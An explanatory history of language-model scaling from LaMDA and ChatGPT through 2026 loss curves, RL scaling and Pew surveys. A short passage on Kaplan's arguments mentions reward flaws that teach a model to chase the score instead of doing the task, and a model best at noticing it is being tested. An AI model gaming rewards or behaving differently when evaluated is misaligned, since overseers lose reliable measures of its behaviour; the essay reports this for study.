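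Google presented LaMDA, Meena's successor, at its developer conference in May 2021, with sample conversations in which it answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Google said it was still working on LaMDA's factual accuracy and checking whether it met the company's published AI principles. The largest LaMDA had 137 billion parameters, and its developers had tuned it on people's ratings of its replies. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two of its researchers, left that year in frustration at Google's refusal to release it. They founded Character.AI, which opened a site for chatting with invented characters in September 2022.

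Most people who heard of LaMDA heard of it through Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job included testing whether it would produce hateful or discriminatory language. On 11 June 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Lemoine had come to believe LaMDA was sentient. He published a transcript, edited together from several sessions, in which LaMDA's replies described a fear of being turned off. Google had already put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, and it fired him in July. It said its ethicists and technical staff had reviewed his concerns and that the evidence did not support them.

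A language model trained on human conversation will produce text about fear when someone asks about it, so the transcript was poor evidence of sentience. It was better evidence of how well a large model could hold a conversation, but the news coverage was mainly about whether the machine was alive. Readers who sensibly decided that it wasn't could easily have dismissed the rest of the story, and they couldn't try LaMDA themselves. In August Google began letting small groups of Americans use an app called AI Test Kitchen, which offered three narrow demos of LaMDA, including a chat limited to the subject of dogs.

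### Meta's Galactica

Meta, Facebook's parent company, was more willing to publish. In May 2022 it began sharing OPT, a model the size of GPT-3, with researchers who asked for it. In August it put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that also had 175 billion parameters, on a website open to anyone in the United States. Meta argued that talking to the public was the best way to improve the chatbot. Journalists soon got it to insult Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

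On 15 November Meta released Galactica, a model with 120 billion parameters trained on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other reference works. Meta presented it as a way to cope with the volume of scientific publications. Visitors to its website could ask it to summarise research, solve mathematics problems and write encyclopedia articles. Scientists quickly posted examples of confident-sounding nonsense, including invented references and an article on the history of bears in space. Meta took the demonstration down after three days but left the model available for researchers to download. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, complained on Twitter that people could no longer have fun "casually misusing it".

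ChatGPT came out two weeks after Galactica and also invented facts and references, but the public tolerated this, probably partly because the two companies had set different expectations. Meta offered Galactica to scientists as a source of knowledge, where an invented reference defeats the purpose. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT as an experiment and listed "plausible-sounding but incorrect" answers first among its limitations.

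### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, saying that it wanted users' feedback and hoped to learn about problems it did not know of (OpenAI, 2022). It had trained ChatGPT with the same three steps as InstructGPT, adding conversations in which contractors wrote both the user's part and the assistant's. The underlying model belonged to the GPT-3.5 series and had finished training early in 2022. Pachocki, writing for OpenAI in 2026, described GPT-3.5 as capable of fluent conversation.

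OpenAI expected little from ChatGPT. On the OpenAI Podcast episode *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025), the host, Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI employee, recalled that GPT-3.5 had already been out for months. He said that, judged by test scores, ChatGPT was the same thing with an interface that needed less careful prompting. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, said that on the evening before the launch Sutskever asked the model ten hard questions and found only about five of the answers acceptable, which left the company unsure whether to go ahead. Some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and according to one of them, the highest guess was 100,000.

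Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced that ChatGPT had reached a million users in five days. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the podcast that on the first day he thought the dashboard was broken, and on the third he was sure the excitement would pass. Altman also predicted at the staff Christmas party that the excitement would die down. The company ran out of GPUs and database connections, and the site kept going offline.

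Chen and Turley had reason to describe ChatGPT's success as accidental, since such a story flatters a company, and they were speaking on OpenAI's own programme almost three years later. But the server failures support their account, because a company that expected millions of users would have prepared for them. Chen's explanation is that people who build a model get used to its abilities so quickly that they can't see it as a newcomer would. That would explain why the company with the most faith in scaling did not foresee that the result would impress the public.

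The figure of a million is OpenAI's own count. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) reported that "some estimates" put the total at 100 million in January 2023. The best-known estimate came from analysts at the bank UBS, using web-traffic data from Similarweb. Traffic data can count one person more than once, so the estimate is rough. For comparison, the AI commentator Alan Thompson estimated in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (2022) that GPT-3 had taken about two years to reach a million subscribers.

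### Google's response, and a prediction that failed

At a staff meeting in December, Google employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, since it had already built LaMDA. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, answered that Google had to be more cautious than a startup because people trust its search results and it had more reputation to lose. Later that month the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on a version of LaMDA. Microsoft was already building OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine and Office software, under a deal that MIT Technology Review put at $10 billion.

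Gwern had predicted a different outcome in May 2022, writing in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the largest companies would be "too terrified of PR" to let people use powerful models directly. The companies would instead use the models out of sight, to rank search results or answer questions, and startups would produce the striking applications. Gwern also thought the gap between the best AI and the AI people used every day was wider than it had been for a long time. People still judged the field by poor results from free translation and captioning services, while Google's PaLM was far better than the chatbot in an Alexa speaker.

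Gwern later added a note calling the forecast about the large companies the essay's "most important wrong prediction". In Gwern's view, ChatGPT had been a "Sputnik moment" that panicked these companies into dropping their caution. The original reasoning was partly sound, since Google did behave as Gwern described until the end of 2022 and the breakthrough came from a much smaller company. Gwern's error was to treat the large companies' caution as fixed, when it depended on their rivals being cautious too. The problems Google had cited remained in February 2023, when Bard got a fact about the James Webb Space Telescope wrong in its first advertisement. But once a competitor had millions of users, Google could also lose by waiting.

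### The three releases compared

| | GPT-2, 2019 | GPT-3, 2020 | ChatGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1.5 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters | a GPT-3.5 model whose size OpenAI did not publish |
| Instruction tuning | none | none at first; on by default from January 2022 | yes, including training on conversations |
| Interface | files to download, or another developer's website | an API and a test page for developers | a chat page |
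| Price | free | free for two months, then a charge per token | free |
| Who could use it | programmers, or any visitor to the website | approved applicants until November 2021, then anyone in a supported country who signed up | anyone in a supported country who signed up |

Everything in the table except the price changed between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, so the three launches alone cannot show which change mattered. Some other releases from the same years help because they changed only one or two things.

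GPT-2 already had a free, easy-to-use interface in TalkToTransformer, a website Adam King built after OpenAI began its staged release. People enjoyed it, but it did not change the general view of AI. A simple interface was evidently not enough when the model was small and often became incoherent. In 2022, OpenAI's API offered open access to a large, instruction-tuned model but attracted little public interest, so it is hard to credit ChatGPT's success to instruction tuning alone.

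The closest thing to a controlled experiment took place in the week of the launch, when OpenAI released two closely related models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* covered both ChatGPT and davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI sold through its API. Developers took an interest in davinci-003, while ChatGPT had a million users within days. Given how closely related the models were, most of the difference in public attention must have come from the way OpenAI offered them. But the comparison doesn't isolate any one feature, because ChatGPT was free, was open to people who had never heard of an API, let users ask follow-up questions, and had extra training on dialogue.

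BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with as many parameters as GPT-3, was free for the American public to use on a chat page, but its audience stayed small. Its answers were noticeably worse than ChatGPT's, which suggests that a free chat page would attract a large audience only if the model was good enough to be worth using. LaMDA might have been good enough, but almost nobody had access to it.

These cases fit the explanation that the public reacted only when a capable, well-tuned model was also effortless to access. But there are only a handful of cases, and the companies chose when and how to release each model, often based on how good they thought it was. The cases also can't show how capable the model had to be. If OpenAI had released InstructGPT on a free chat page in January 2022, the public might have reacted ten months earlier, or might have briefly tried it and lost interest. Gwern thinks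 it could have taken a model as capable as GPT-4 to convince the public, and points out that ordinary people don't know in advance what will convince them.

People also learned much less about scaling from the launch than about what one model could do. Users could see that ChatGPT wrote passable essays, but they had no smaller version to compare it with and no loss figure. Because OpenAI did not publish the model's size, even experts could not have placed it on the 2020 scaling curves.

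## 2023 to 2026: disputes over a limit, and the laboratories' own curves

OpenAI kept GPT-4's size secret too, but this time it published a scaling curve. The technical report released with the model on 14 March 2023 charts loss against compute for a series of much smaller models. OpenAI's researchers fitted a power law to models that had used about 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4, extended the line, and found that GPT-4's loss fell almost exactly on it. They measured the loss on code from OpenAI's own codebase that had been held out of training.

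Before GPT-4 had finished training, they used models with at most a thousandth of its compute to predict how often it would solve the short Python problems that OpenAI had written for Codex. This forecast was accurate too, although they had to average over groups of problems because a larger model sometimes does worse on a single one. Other abilities remained hard to forecast. In one test in the report, models had to judge whether a bet that turned out badly had been sensible given the odds. Larger models did progressively worse on it up to GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

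Nobody outside OpenAI could check any of this. The chart shows compute only relative to GPT-4's. OpenAI withheld the model's size, compute and training data, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI later estimated GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, more than 60 times GPT-3's.

### A finite supply of text

After Chinchilla, laboratories needed text as much as chips. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI warned that models might use up high-quality text within a few years. In a 2024 revision of their paper, *Will We Run Out of Data?*, they estimated the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion) and expected models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. They were more optimistic than in 2022 because well-filtered web pages had proved about as good for training as books, and models can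 read the same text several times and still learn from it.

The Chinchilla rule gives a rough estimate of when the shortage would begin to matter. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2.7 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations, over a thousand times the estimate for GPT-4. But at the 1,900 tokens per parameter that Meta used for its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the same text is enough for a model with only 160 billion parameters, and runs out after about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that the leading models train on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule suggests, so the lower estimate is more realistic.

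Laboratories can also train on text written by other models, known as synthetic data. They use it widely, but outsiders know little about how well it works. Patel and Han did not test it. They warn that if synthetic data brings only limited gains, the main source of progress in pretraining will stall, though they have no particular reason to expect that.

### The disappointing runs of 2024

In November 2024 *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Both reports relied on unnamed insiders, and Altman replied within days that there was no wall.

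OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Altman called it a giant, expensive model and warned that it would not top the benchmarks. It cost developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times as much as GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew it from the API that July.

The losses OpenAI published in 2026 suggest the reports were right about the run. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's. Under the 2020 compute law, that increase should have lowered the loss by 11 per cent, from 0.91 to about 0.81. The loss fell by less than 4 per cent, to 0.876.

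Nearness to the floor does not explain GPT-4.5's small improvement over GPT-4. In Liu and Gore's version of the law, which includes a floor, ten times the compute removes about 32 per cent of the loss above it. If GPT-4.5's fall of 0.034 was that 32 per cent, GPT-4 was only about 0.11 above the floor, which would put the floor at about 0.80. But OpenAI has since trained a model with a loss of 0.732, below that floor. Either something else held the run back, such as its data or training settings, or the comparison is faulty. GPT-4 used an older tokenizer, which could account for some of the difference.

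### Sutskever, LeCun, Hooker and Marcus

Sutskever's doubts carried the most weight, because few people had done more to promote scaling. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. That November he told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off, and in December he told a large AI conference that pretraining as researchers knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. A year later he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, with bigger computers.

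OpenAI's loss has fallen about twice as far since early 2025 as it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Sutskever was wrong if he meant that pretraining could not improve models further. GPT-4.5 does support him if he meant that the same recipe with more compute would disappoint. He was also raising money for a company whose selling point was new research, which is a reason for some caution about his account of the field.

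Yann LeCun of Meta objected to the design itself. He argued that a language model's mistakes accumulate because it writes one token at a time and cannot take any back. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of sending the answer off course, the chance that a 1,000-token answer stays on course is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. This calculation assumes that a model cannot recover from a mistake, but models that reason at length often notice an error and try again from an earlier step. They also do better on hard problems when they write more, whereas by LeCun's argument they should do worse.

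LeCun also compared the text that trains a large model with what a child sees by the age of four. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second. That gives roughly 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, about as much as the training text. He concludes that text alone will not produce human-level intelligence. Better results in mathematics and programming don't answer this objection to the strong hypothesis, since neither depends much on seeing the world, and it remains unresolved.

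Sara Hooker, who used to lead research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. She has pointed out that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, released in 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters. Llama 3 was trained on more text but used only about a fifth of Falcon's compute. This is good evidence that method and data matter a great deal, but weak evidence against scale, because Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model used much the same recipe as the small one and was far better.

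Gary Marcus had made a similar argument for longer. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, from March 2022, he argued that scaling laws are observations that could stop holding at any time, and that they do not measure understanding. He treated the reports of November 2024 as confirmation. He was right that nothing guaranteed the trend, but it continued with GPT-4, released a year after his essay. He can fairly claim to have predicted that pretraining alone would not produce the systems that later did so well. Those systems were also trained with reinforcement learning, and many use outside tools such as a program that runs their code.

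### Reinforcement learning becomes a second thing to scale

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI wrote that the model's exam results came mostly from pretraining and that training on human feedback made little difference to them. Training after pretraining made more difference in o1, which OpenAI previewed in September 2024. The model writes a long chain of reasoning before each answer, and its reward in training comes from a program that checks whether the answer is right, whereas InstructGPT's came from a model of people's preferences.

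On the AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems and o1 solved 74 per cent with one attempt at each. OpenAI also published two charts, one showing o1's accuracy rising steadily with the compute spent on reinforcement learning and the other showing it rising with the time spent thinking about each problem. Both compute axes were logarithmic and had no numbers.

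In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a base model with reinforcement learning alone, using no worked examples written by people. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek later put the cost of this stage at $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for the base model's final pretraining run. At those prices, a laboratory could spend ten times as much on reinforcement learning and still spend less on it than on pretraining. OpenAI used about ten times as much compute to train o3 as it had for o1. By July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was using about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining.

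Further growth in reinforcement learning requires much more compute once it uses as much as pretraining. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the combined total by about 9 per cent if it starts at 1 per cent of pretraining compute, but multiplies it by 5.5 if the two start equal.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI, estimated from OpenAI's charts that raising o1's AIME score from about 20 to about 80 per cent took either 100 times more thinking per problem or 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. He concluded that the easy gains were nearly over. His estimate depends on charts without numbers and on a single contest, but few better figures were public.

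Devvrit Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), measured the returns directly, using more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. The share of held-out problems a model solved, $R$, followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. If $B$ is 1, ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ gives 91 per cent of the possible gain, and another tenfold increase adds 8 percentage points. The researchers could forecast a long run from its early results, much as a laboratory forecasts a large pretraining run from small ones. But the ceiling is specific to the base model and the set of problems, and a laboratory can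 raise it by changing either. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that Anthropic sees scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time on a wide variety of tasks, but he gave no figures.

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that a base model given many attempts solved more problems than the version tuned with reinforcement learning, which suggests that the tuning made good answers more frequent without creating new ones. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained for much longer and found problems that only the tuned model solved. The effect may depend on how long the training lasts, and small models may not behave like large ones.

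Progress sped up while people were reporting that it had hit a wall. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared straight and curved trends on four measures of ability. Progress had sped up on three of them, apparently because of reasoning models.

### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published Pachocki's essay with the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. He wanted laboratories to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until people had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. The losses were measured on a fixed, held-out snapshot of company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table adds figures from 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's and Anthropic's charts. The ability score is Anthropic's version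 of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Year | Loss | Perplexity | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 2.5 | 127 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 2.5 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 2.4 | 137 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 2.5 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 2.1 | 176.4 |
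| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.1 | |

Pachocki said that GPT-4, with a loss of 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, which led OpenAI to develop the training behind o1. He said OpenAI had given its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76 that began to solve them one after another. He expects similar changes in ability at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

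The loss curve is nearly flat for almost three years. thezvi points out that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. The loss began to drop again with GPT-5.3, and the drop to GPT-6.2 was far larger than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

Pretraining research could have continued while the loss stayed flat. OpenAI could have been reaching GPT-4's loss with less and less compute, which would make its models cheaper. Raschka, who took the chart as proof that pretraining had not hit a plateau, said he would still love to see the same losses plotted against compute. The chart plots loss against time, so it is not a scaling law. As a rough check, the fall from 0.91 to 0.761 would take about 36 times as much compute under the 2020 compute law. Compute for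 the industry's largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, which would produce that increase in about two and a half years, while OpenAI took more than three and a half. By this estimate, the size of the fall is unremarkable but its timing is odd.

Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to research and investment in compute that began long before, and less to AI doing the research. But he says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models.

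He also lists weaknesses in the measure. Companies train and test on different data, loss does not correspond to any task people care about, and it misses advances outside pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning. As losses approach the unknown floor, gains will also look smaller, though he thinks each one will matter more. He left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart because they had trained on too little code for the test to measure them fairly.

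### Could the shape be an artefact?

According to thezvi, Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured the losses produced the curve's shape. thezvi doubts this but concedes that it is possible, and says OpenAI admits that the amount of held-out text is small.

A change of tokenizer is one possible reason for the apparent plateau in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used an older tokenizer with a smaller vocabulary, and thezvi is unsure whether OpenAI corrected for the change at GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens and so a higher loss on each. If the new tokenizer used 5 per cent fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 on the old scale, and much of the plateau would disappear. This could not explain the steep fall in 2026 if the newer models all share a tokenizer.

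The choice of code could matter for the later years, because laboratories have put great effort into programming. A model trained on more code will get better at predicting code even if it predicts other text no better. The fall in 2026 might therefore be smaller on ordinary prose.

Figures from two other companies make it unlikely that OpenAI's curve is purely an artefact. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test data and got 0.819, about the same as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test gives sensible results for a model that OpenAI did not build. Anthropic published its losses two weeks later, using different data, and its curve had much the same shape as OpenAI's.

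### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December in reply to Pachocki. Anthropic uses its own data and units, so the numbers below cannot be compared with OpenAI's.

| Model | Date | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | between the two | 0.279 | 132.9 |
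| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Strongest internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Proportional changes are easier to compare than the levels. Anthropic's loss fell by about 19 per cent between early 2025 and November 2026, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the internal model, and OpenAI's fell by about the same proportion from o3 to its own unreleased model. The close match is partly luck, but the same measurement error is unlikely to have produced the same plateau and drop at two companies using different test data. Their results could still share a bias if both had trained on much more code.

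Kaplan gives three reasons why loss would be a poor basis for a limit. The first is that models with the same loss can have very different scores. In the tables, the three Claude Sonnet models have practically the same loss, but their scores differ by more than 10 points. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss and differ by 15.5 points. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is more capable.

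His second reason is that a company could easily make its loss look worse. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, train on a slightly different objective, or leave a mismatch between the formats of the test and training text. None of these changes has to harm the finished product, and customers never see the loss.

Third, a cap on pretraining would push companies to apply heavy reinforcement learning to smaller base models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning exercises, and a flaw in the reward for one can teach a model to chase the score instead of doing the task. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the smallest of four recent models scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the best at noticing that it was being tested.

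These policy arguments also bear on the scaling hypothesis. If a company can raise its loss without hurting its product, loss is an incomplete guide to ability even when everyone is honest. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found another sign of this in OpenAI's figures. According to 凤凰网, METR calculated that the loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since the start of 2026, but that gains on the Epoch index had not sped up nearly as much.

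### Most 2026 Claude models took under 10<sup>26</sup> operations

On the same day, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best available at the time, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and many with far fewer. A total of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is about 320 times GPT-3's compute and five times the estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which xAI released in early 2025, used more than 10<sup>26</sup>.

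Sam McCandlish, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling paper with Kaplan and is now Anthropic's chief architect, explained the figure in posts that IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* summarises. He said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used, and that much of the recent gain in ability had come from better algorithms. He admitted that publishing the figure would put the company at some competitive disadvantage, but thought it mattered too much to keep secret. Kaplan added that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single run. Some laws use that amount to decide which models to regulate.

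Two of the people who first measured how loss falls with compute were now saying that the compute used in a training run is a poor guide to what a model can do. This does not contradict their earlier work, because the 2020 laws describe what happens when a laboratory changes only the scale, and Anthropic has been changing the other factors. The figure also covers only single training runs. Kaplan says compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

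### How much is scale, and how much is method?

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic attempt to separate the two. They used 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate a single number for each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The Epoch index uses the same method. On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

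They then assumed that ability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

where $C_m$ is a model's ability, $F_m$ is its training compute and $b$ is the quality of the recipe, meaning everything else about how the developers trained it, including the data. To find $k$, they looked at families of models that share a recipe and differ mainly in size. They had enough data for only three, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, and the average was 0.168. By that figure, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's ability.

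The ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year. Improvements in the recipe accounted for about 0.30 of that, which is equivalent to needing one-sixth as much compute each year to reach the same ability. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's other estimates, so the two sources contributed roughly equally to progress.

These estimates are very uncertain. The Llama 3.1 models alone imply a 20-fold saving each year and the Llama 2 models a fourfold one, and Ho and colleagues give an overall range from 1 to 50. If the recipe added as little as 0.1 a year, scale accounts for most of the gain, and if it added 0.5, scale accounts for almost none. Ho and colleagues also count the switch to reasoning models as a better recipe. Someone who regards reinforcement learning as another form of scaling would credit part of that gain to scale.

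Patel and Han ran controlled experiments on pretraining alone. They trained small models with different combinations of the best public training method and the best public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models' scores on 10 fairly easy benchmarks, because they could not compare losses between models trained on different data. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and better training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44, or a little under 2 per year.

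That is far less than sixfold, which is understandable given that Patel and Han used only published methods, left out reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and stopped at 10<sup>19</sup> operations, about 30,000 times less than GPT-3 took. They warn that careful data selection probably matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste. They also think better designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, by keeping training stable and making better use of memory. An experiment with small models can't detect that benefit. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes, for example, that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grows with scale.

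Scale and method are hard to separate even in principle, because a design that helps only in large models shows no benefit in a small experiment. A laboratory without much compute might never find it.

By 2026 AI models were also doing some of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data and about 15 interviews. Ability scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR thought most of the speed-up in October 2026 came from AI helping with research, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts METR's rough estimate at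 80 per cent.

Compute still mattered, because METR ruled out only a change in how fast it was growing, and compute that grows at its usual pace contributes as much progress as before. The 80 per cent applies only to the extra speed, so if progress doubled, about 40 per cent of all current progress would have come from AI's help.

There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and the earlier years may have been unusually slow. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks Anthropic's index probably contains more programming tasks than Epoch AI's. METR gave very little weight to staff who said the newest model made them 12 times more productive. It saw no sign that a shortage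 of compute, data or ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months, but had changed its mind about this several times during the investigation and was not confident.

### The three claims after 2026

The narrow claim has held up well. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from runs that used 10,000 times less compute, and losses at two companies have kept falling, to far below the level where some observers thought they had stopped. But the curves from 2026 are weaker evidence for the claim than they seem, because they give no compute figures and the training recipes changed from one model to the next. The large run that produced GPT-4.5 also probably missed its trend.

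GPT-4.5 is some of the best evidence for the middle claim, that lower loss brings broader ability, even though its own loss was disappointing. Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o had the heavy reinforcement learning that produced o1, so pretraining probably accounts for most of the 10 points between them. The gains of 2026 are much larger and fit the claim, but reinforcement learning improved at the same time. The Claude Sonnet models are evidence against any version of the claim in which only loss matters.

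The strong hypothesis has the least support. Scaling up text prediction did not by itself produce the reasoning models, and improvements in data and method seem to have mattered about as much as compute. One can still defend a version that allows for reinforcement learning and steadily improving methods, because all these systems are still based on the Transformer, but that version depends heavily on researchers' work. In 2020 Gwern estimated that matching people at predicting text would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. Six years later Anthropic was training some of the world's most capable models with less than 320 times GPT-3's compute, and nobody in 2020 had forecast how much of the difference better methods would make up.

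## 2023 to 2026: public recognition and the reasons for the delay

Two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Pew Research Center asked a national sample of American adults how much they had heard or read about artificial intelligence. Only 26 per cent said a lot, and 15 per cent said nothing at all. Pew has repeated the question every year, so its surveys are the best record of how awareness spread. They are less useful for measuring whether people know that the models keep improving. Pollsters have seldom asked about that, and someone can use ChatGPT every day without knowing it.

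### What Americans told Pew

The newest detailed figures come from a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, which *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares with Pew's earlier results. The table's last column shows how many people felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The 2021 and 2025 figures in that column come from *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026), and the 2026 figure comes from *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026). A row can combine surveys from different months of the same year.

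| Year | Had heard a lot about AI | Had heard nothing about AI | Used ChatGPT | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | | | | 37% |
| 2022 (December) | 26% | 15% | | 38% |
| 2023 | 33% | 10% | 18% | 52% |
| 2024 | 40% | 6% | 23% | 51% |
| 2025 | 47% | 5% | 34% | 50% |
| 2026 | 48% | 3% | 44% | 52% |

The share who had heard a lot nearly doubled, but almost all of the increase came before the summer of 2025. Use of ChatGPT was still rising quickly, and the table may understate the latest increase because Pew changed its question. Until 2025 it asked whether people had ever used ChatGPT, and in 2026 it asked whether they "ever use" it, so someone who tried it once in 2023 and gave up might have answered yes to the first question and no to the second. About half of adults still used no chatbot in 2026. Of these, 60 per cent gave lack of interest as a major reason, and two-thirds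 thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

Concern followed a different pattern from use, jumping by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023 and then hardly moving for three years. In that time OpenAI went from GPT-4 to models that solve open mathematics problems, so concern should have kept rising if it had followed the models' abilities. However, Pew's question offers only three answers, so someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 could not report being much more worried in 2026.

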